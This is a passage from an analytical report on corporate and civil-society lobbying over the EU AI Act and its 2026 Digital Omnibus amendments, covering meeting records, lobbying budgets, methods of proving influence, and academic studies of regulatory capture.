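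A twenty-person firm will therefore be able to cite a legal duty when it asks Google for help, but not until December 2027, because Article 25 is among the rules that the Omnibus postponed.

### What Siemens wanted

Siemens had a different complaint from Meta or Google. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, refused to sign a letter asking for a postponement because he thought it did not go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. Techzine links his refusal to a letter from companies that included Google and Meta. Busch and the head of the German software company SAP wanted the EU to revise the AI Act itself. (Some reports list Siemens among the signatories of the July letter. The company that signed was Siemens Energy, which is separate.)

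Manufacturers had good reason to be disappointed by a delay, because it only postpones the date on which they must meet two sets of requirements. A company that makes factory machines already has to show that they meet EU safety law. If it adds AI to a machine's safety system, it must also meet the requirements of the AI Act. OpenAI has little to gain from changing the rules for machinery, because its main product is a model and the services built on it.

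In the spring of 2026, just before the final negotiations, the heads of Siemens, SAP, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia and Mistral published a joint letter. heise's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that they wanted companies to develop industrial AI without overlapping rules. They also asked for changes to competition and merger law that would help European companies grow by buying each other. Mistral had also signed the July 2025 letter, which backed a pause in the rules for model makers.

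The TÜV Association, which represents German product-testing organisations, opposed separate rules for each industry. It argued that uniform requirements for high-risk AI were the core of the Act, and that abandoning them would produce a patchwork of rules. Its members make money from testing products, so it has a financial interest in the rules. But its concern is reasonable, since a hospital might buy a medical device, a lift and a cleaning robot whose AI had to meet three different sets of requirements.

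The manufacturers got much of what they wanted:

- **Machinery.** Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- **Other products.** For medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products, the Commission can switch off individual requirements of the AI Act where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to say where.
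- **Safety components.** AI that only improves a machine's performance, convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A camera system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close still counts. Software that only saves electricity generally does not.

These changes are permanent, unlike the delay. Manufacturers will still face some rules on AI, because the requirements for machines under the other law are supposed to be just as protective. How protective they turn out to be depends on what the Commission writes over the next two years, and manufacturers will lobby over it.

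The seven executives' letter probably did not start this argument. The negotiators had failed to agree on the same products before it came out, so some of them must already have held these views.

### The January 2026 analysis

In January 2026, while the proposal was still under negotiation, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an analysis comparing the Commission's proposed changes to AI and data law with the industry's submissions. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts eight major changes and says that seven align closely with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The eighth seems to be a change to the rules on automated decisions, which the two campaign groups attribute mainly to insurers.

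Three of the eight changes concerned the AI Act. The Commission's proposal on registration very closely matched what industry associations had asked for. Providers that use the Article 6(3) filter to exempt a system have to enter it in a public database. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration, and Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, wanted to end it for exempt systems. The Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that requires providers to register exempt systems.

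The campaign groups wrote that this would remove "any possibility of public oversight" of companies' decisions. That goes a little too far, because providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request. But an authority can't easily request documents about a system it doesn't know exists. Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons in it.

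The delay also matches what lobbyists asked for, but this is weaker evidence of who influenced the Commission, because Poland, the Czech Republic and dozens of European companies had asked for a delay too, and the standards really were late. The Act's bans and the EU's laws on data protection and discrimination already apply, so the campaign groups are wrong to say that companies could release risky systems "without any safeguards" in the meantime.

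The third change concerned sensitive data, which the original Act let makers of high-risk systems use to detect and correct bias. Google and the trade association ITI wanted to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the final law largely does so. The campaign groups warned that companies could gather people's most sensitive data to train AI, but the law lets companies use it only to detect and correct bias, only if other data would not work, and only until they have corrected the bias. The Commission had proposed allowing such use where "necessary", but Parliament and the Council restored "strictly necessary".

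There is a reasonable case for the change, because a developer can't check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently without some way of telling them apart. The campaign groups reply that statistical corrections for bias often don't work. Even if that is true, the data could still help a developer discover bias.

The analysis has a more basic weakness. It starts with the changes the Commission proposed and looks for companies that wanted them, so it leaves out most of what the companies asked for and did not get. Starting with their demands gives a more mixed picture:

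| Demand | Who made it | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the duties on general-purpose models | Meta, Mistral and other European companies | No | No |
| Tie the start of the high-risk rules to standards | CCIA, DigitalEurope | Yes, with a delay of up to 16 months | No, fixed dates |
| End registration of exempt systems | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Yes | No, but a shorter form |
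| Allow sensitive data for bias checks in all systems and models | Google, ITI | Yes | Yes, under a stricter test |
| Remove overlapping rules for industrial AI | Siemens, SAP, Airbus, Mistral and others | Not the main changes described above | Largely for machinery, possibly for other products |

The Commission was more receptive to the companies' requests than Parliament and the Council, which removed or tightened several of the proposals that matched them. But the industrial firms made their largest gains during the negotiations. Model makers' most important demand, a pause in their own duties, failed at every stage.

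Google, Meta and Microsoft did not answer the campaign groups' allegations when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to (*EU*). DigitalEurope rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims in a second report, about a different law. The Commission's general defence of the Omnibus is that it reduces costs without lowering protection. According to the final law, consultations also showed that companies needed more help to comply. Companies supplied much of that evidence because they have to follow the rules, so their requests and the proposal would probably have been somewhat similar even without any special influence.

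The other changes in the analysis belong to a separate proposal on data, which the Commission presented on the same day. It would amend the EU's data protection law to say that companies can use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent. People could still opt out. Companies would have to try to keep sensitive data out of their training sets and delete any they found. If deleting it took disproportionate effort, they could keep it as long as the model did not reveal it. CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for firmer recognition of legitimate interests, and Dot Europe had argued that developers need sensitive data to make AI accurate and fair, particularly in healthcare. The change for ordinary personal data is smaller than it sounds, because Europe's data protection authorities had already addressed this use of legitimate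 interests in a non-binding opinion. The exception for sensitive data would matter more, since a developer with billions of web pages could often say that finding and deleting every mention of someone's health was too much work. The proposal moved more slowly than the AI Act amendments. When the AI negotiations were nearly over, the Jacques Delors Centre was still urging parliamentary committees to request an impact assessment. The law that took effect in July 2026 did not include the data proposal.

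## Meetings, spending and the problem of proving influence

Campaign groups compared the Digital Omnibus with industry's submissions and concluded that large technology companies had shaped it. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* quotes a Commission spokesperson who "firmly rejects" this and says that civil society, small companies and academics had "equal opportunity to provide input". Meeting records can partly test the spokesperson's claim because they show who got access, but it is much harder to determine whether that access changed the law.

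### Who met the lawmakers

Corporate Europe Observatory took its figures from the records of lobby meetings that members of Parliament publish. By 16 January 2023, these listed 35,287 meetings on all subjects. The researchers counted a meeting as AI-related if its description mentioned AI or Parliament's special committee on AI, which left 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists. They repeated the count in October 2023 and added meetings with senior Commission officials.

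| Meetings on AI | Parliament, to January 2023 | Parliament, 2023 | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| Companies and trade associations | 565 (56%) | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
| Civil society | 130 (13%) | About 10% | 12 (12%) |

(The lower shares of 66% and 86% in Vranken, in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, appear to be the same counts rounded down.)

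Google led the first count with 28 meetings, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14, Siemens with 12, EDRi with 11 and Meta with 10. Google, Microsoft and Meta together account for only about 5% of the total, so most of the 56% consists of other companies and associations. These did not all want the same thing. The count groups lobbyists by type, not opinion, so a publishers' association that wanted AI developers to disclose their training data would be in the same category as Google.

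These shares of meetings can be compared with the shares of answers to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 answers from organisations in the EU. Businesses and their associations sent 40% and NGOs 22%. If that is roughly the mix of organisations that cared about the law, companies got more than their share of meetings in Parliament and far more than their share at the top of the Commission. The comparison is rough because an organisation normally answers a consultation once but can ask for as many meetings as it likes. Still, it counts against the spokesperson's claim of "equal opportunity", at least for the years when the EU was writing the Act.

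Lobbyists mostly met members who were likely to agree with them. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group had 61% of the industry meetings in the first count but 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left had nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13% of those with industry. Many of these meetings may not have changed anyone's mind, but a friendly member can still put a lobbyist's wording into an amendment.

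A company's meeting count can also rise because it asks for more meetings when the negotiations are going against it. The busiest month of 2023, with 67 meetings, was March, the month Parliament's rapporteurs proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

### Meetings missing from the records

When Corporate Europe Observatory made its first count, only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings. Some did so only after the researchers contacted them. Nobody in the far-right Identity and Democracy group had reported any meetings on AI.

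Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told The Brussels Times that Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times since the 2024 elections, compared with once in the whole previous term. The increase may well be real, because these members now number about 180 and can give the centre-right a majority. But the comparison is less reliable if far-right members seldom reported meetings in the previous term, because the earlier count may then be too low.

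Members' assistants did not have to report meetings with lobbyists. One assistant told Corporate Europe Observatory that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants and political advisers because these staff do the drafting. The records may therefore leave out some of the meetings most useful to lobbyists.

National governments are still the biggest gap in the public record. Their diplomats in Brussels did not have to declare meetings, and many member states have no register that lets outsiders trace lobbying contacts at home. Aleph Alpha's meetings with German ministers are known, but there is no comparable list of Mistral's meetings in Paris.

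Freedom-of-information requests have filled some of the gaps by producing minutes, emails and company papers from the Commission and the Swedish government. But officials can black out passages to protect commercial interests or unfinished decisions, and they have no minutes to release if nobody took any.

### Lobbying budgets

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to the campaign groups' counts. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025. That total does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

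These figures cover all EU lobbying, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the money was spent on the AI Act. The same staff may work on data protection, competition and online platforms. The largest increase came after negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023. During that period, companies were also fighting over how the EU would enforce its new laws on digital services and markets.

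Companies also pay for research that supports their case. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. ITIF told SOMO that it was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" to suggest that funding determined its conclusions, and that it had criticised large technology companies too. SOMO replies that companies fund such groups because their work will mostly support the companies' positions. Both can be true, since a company can pay a think tank that already agrees with it to publish more.

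### One request, tested three ways

Researchers infer influence in three main ways. They compare a group's position papers with successive drafts of a law, use minutes and interviews to reconstruct how a decision came about (process tracing), or measure how much of what a group wanted ended up in the law (preference attainment).

During the 2023 trilogues, Microsoft asked national governments to remove "references to independent experts" from the rules for foundation models, according to documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The change would have allowed developers to test their models without outsiders.

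The drafts are consistent with Microsoft having lobbied successfully against mandatory outside testing, but they don't prove it. Parliament's version mentioned independent experts, and Spain's October proposal required outside testing of the most capable models. Article 55 of the final Act requires testing but not outside testers. A deletion contains no wording that could be traced to Microsoft, and other parties also wanted weaker rules. The US government had suggested in August 2023 that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and France, Germany and Italy wanted no binding rules for models at all. Any of these governments could have caused the same deletion. Evidence of influence is stronger when a company proposes unusual wording and the next draft contains it.

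Shared arguments are even weaker evidence of influence. *Justifying AI Regulation*, a study of the feedback on the Act's first draft, found that technology companies, academics, NGOs and public bodies used similar justifications for different ends. A minister who talks about "innovation" did not necessarily get the word from a lobbyist.

Process tracing suggests that Microsoft was probably not the reason compulsory outside testing was dropped. Spain still proposed it in October, after the American suggestion in August. The requirement disappeared after the three governments rebelled in November, so they are the more likely cause. Aleph Alpha had good access to the German government, but in October it had publicly accepted outside testing for closed models. The minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes do not show a negotiator giving up the requirement because a company asked.

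Even good records can mislead. Microsoft's October paper on limiting the rules to the most capable models was dated four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering such a tier. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof of inside knowledge. That is plausible, but Google had already asked in early September for rules covering "only the most capable foundation models", so Microsoft could have been repeating a common industry position. Interviews might settle the matter, though lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their part in a success and officials to play it down. The timing of meetings can mislead too. If French ministers already opposed outside testing, a meeting with Microsoft just before they said so would look decisive even though it changed nothing.

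To measure preference attainment, we can set five of Microsoft's requests from the trilogues beside the final Act.

| Microsoft's request | Final Act | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No references to independent experts | Outside testers optional | Yes |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Definition excludes models in research or development before release | Largely |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Public summary of all training content | No |
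| Transparency rules only for images, audio and video | Rules also cover chatbots and generated text | No |
| Energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Developers document energy consumption | Partly |

Microsoft got about half of what it asked for, so the first row alone gives an incomplete picture. But the score gives all five requests equal weight, and Microsoft may have cared far more about copyright than about testers. A company that wanted the same five things but never contacted anyone would get the same score.

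How much Microsoft gained also depends on which draft is used for comparison. It gained on outside testing compared with Parliament's text, but gained nothing compared with the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules for models. By July 2025 the Code of Practice had made outside evaluation compulsory again, with exemptions, and Microsoft signed it.

Disagreements about who won often depend on the choice of starting point. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) calls the French, German and Italian campaign "largely successful" because most of Parliament's duties disappeared, which is reasonable if the starting point is Parliament's text. SOMO goes further and writes that the governments' plan for self-regulation through codes of conduct "prevailed" in December 2023. This is wrong, because Articles 53 and 55 are binding.

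The most convincing evidence of influence would be a distinctive written request from one group, followed by a change that officials had previously opposed. OpenAI's 2022 white paper comes fairly close because it proposed exact wording, but Google, Microsoft and several governments wanted some of the same changes.

### What academic studies have measured

Tallberg and colleagues studied what organisations wanted from the Act before the Commission drafted it. The consultation asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, including human oversight and the quality of training data. After statistical adjustment, businesses averaged 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and NGOs 4.72. Technology firms scored slightly lower than other businesses, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Businesses in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors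 also wanted laxer rules.

Companies wanted weaker rules than NGOs did, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. This makes influence harder to infer, because nearly everyone had said they wanted some of the high-risk rules in the Commission's draft. Companies could also support human oversight on a questionnaire without committing to anything. The consultation took place in 2020, before anyone had proposed rules for general-purpose models, so it offers little evidence about the dispute over those rules.

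In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared submissions to the same consultation with the final Act. He found that the disagreements did not simply divide industry from civil society. If that is right, the share of meetings that went to "industry" is an even poorer guide to which arguments lawmakers heard.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. They sorted the ways this can happen into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI regulation in Europe, the United States and Britain. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

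The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their categories also leave a lot to judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One mechanism is a government "adopting industry framing", which could describe an official who reached the same view independently. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. News reports are probably a poor source of evidence on lobbying, which mostly happens in private.

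Software can search far more material. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matched lobbyists' position papers with members' speeches and amendments by comparing their meaning. It covers Parliament's work in general, including nearly 105,000 amendments from the 2014–2019 term, but not the AI Act. There is no list of proven cases of influence, so the researchers checked their matches against retweets and declared meetings. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to suggest where to look for influence, but a retweet may only mean that a member and a lobbyist agree, and the declared meetings have all the gaps described above.

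### Dependence on companies' expertise

A company can also influence regulators without asking for anything if the regulators rely on it to explain the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to general-purpose AI.

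The Commission relied on industry expertise early. In 2018 it set up an expert group on AI whose ethical guidelines later informed the first draft of the Act. Google's representative reportedly suggested copying a phrase from the company's own principles into the group's recommendations. Critics disagree about how many of the group's members came from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that nearly half of its 52 experts represented businesses, while SOMO says that 37 of 56 represented the technology industry. Different ways of classifying people may explain some of the gap. The think tank CEPS led the study behind the Commission's impact assessment, and was later one of the contractors that critics objected to during the drafting of the Code.

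*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compares those guidelines with the Act and the Code of Practice. It argues that the Code makes companies co-producers of the rules, because signatories write their own safety frameworks and set the criteria for acceptable risk. This is a fair description of the Code, but reading the finished texts can't show that companies obtained this arrangement by lobbying, and EU product law has long let manufacturers assess many of their own products. The paper also treats it as significant that the Act never mentions the large technology companies, though laws seldom name the firms they regulate.

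Regulators can reduce their dependence on developers by hiring their own experts. *Shared responsibility, unequal power* (Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) recommends strengthening organisations that serve the public interest and reducing private companies' power over regulation. The AI Office's independence depends largely on whether its small safety team can test a model without relying on the developer's account of it.

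### The lobby for stricter rules

Consumer and digital rights groups also had access to members of Parliament. BEUC, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch had 38 recorded meetings with them by January 2023, compared with 52 for Google, Microsoft and Meta. Campaigners told Corporate Europe Observatory that they found Parliament more receptive than the Council.

Good arguments and many allies did not guarantee success. In 2023 more than a hundred organisations opposed the filter that lets providers decide that a listed system is not high-risk. Parliament's legal service also criticised it, writing that it left producers "wide room" to decide for themselves. Negotiators adjusted the filter but kept it.

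Rightsholders were better placed in some ways. Publishers, news agencies and record companies are businesses with their own lobbyists, and the Act's copyright duties went further than Parliament had proposed. Governments could also support them without appearing hostile to industry.

The Future of Life Institute and other organisations concerned with catastrophic risks wanted strict rules for the most capable models. They often sided with the rights groups but had different priorities, a division that Fenner (2026) examines in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk helped large companies by giving them access to politicians and drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. The Code of Practice's list of risks that developers must assess includes loss of control but not discrimination, which suited the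 safety organisations better than the rights groups.

Corporate Europe Observatory says that rights advocates have far less money and staff than the large technology companies. It doesn't give the advocates' budgets, so the size of the gap is unclear. SOMO's point about funding also applies to the advocates' side, since a donor who supports research on corporate lobbying presumably expects it to find evidence of such lobbying.

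These groups were still campaigning in 2026. MLex's *EU AI simplification package risks 'loophole' in AI Act scope* reports that in April, consumer, healthcare and civil society organisations urged the Commission not to narrow the Act's scope. EDRi also coordinated an appeal by 35 organisations and researchers to set up the Advisory Forum, which the Act provides for so that civil society, among others, has a say in how the EU applies the law. CADE's *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum* reports that applications had closed in September 2025 but that the forum still did not exist. The companies that signed the Code of Practice already had a taskforce chaired by the AI Office.
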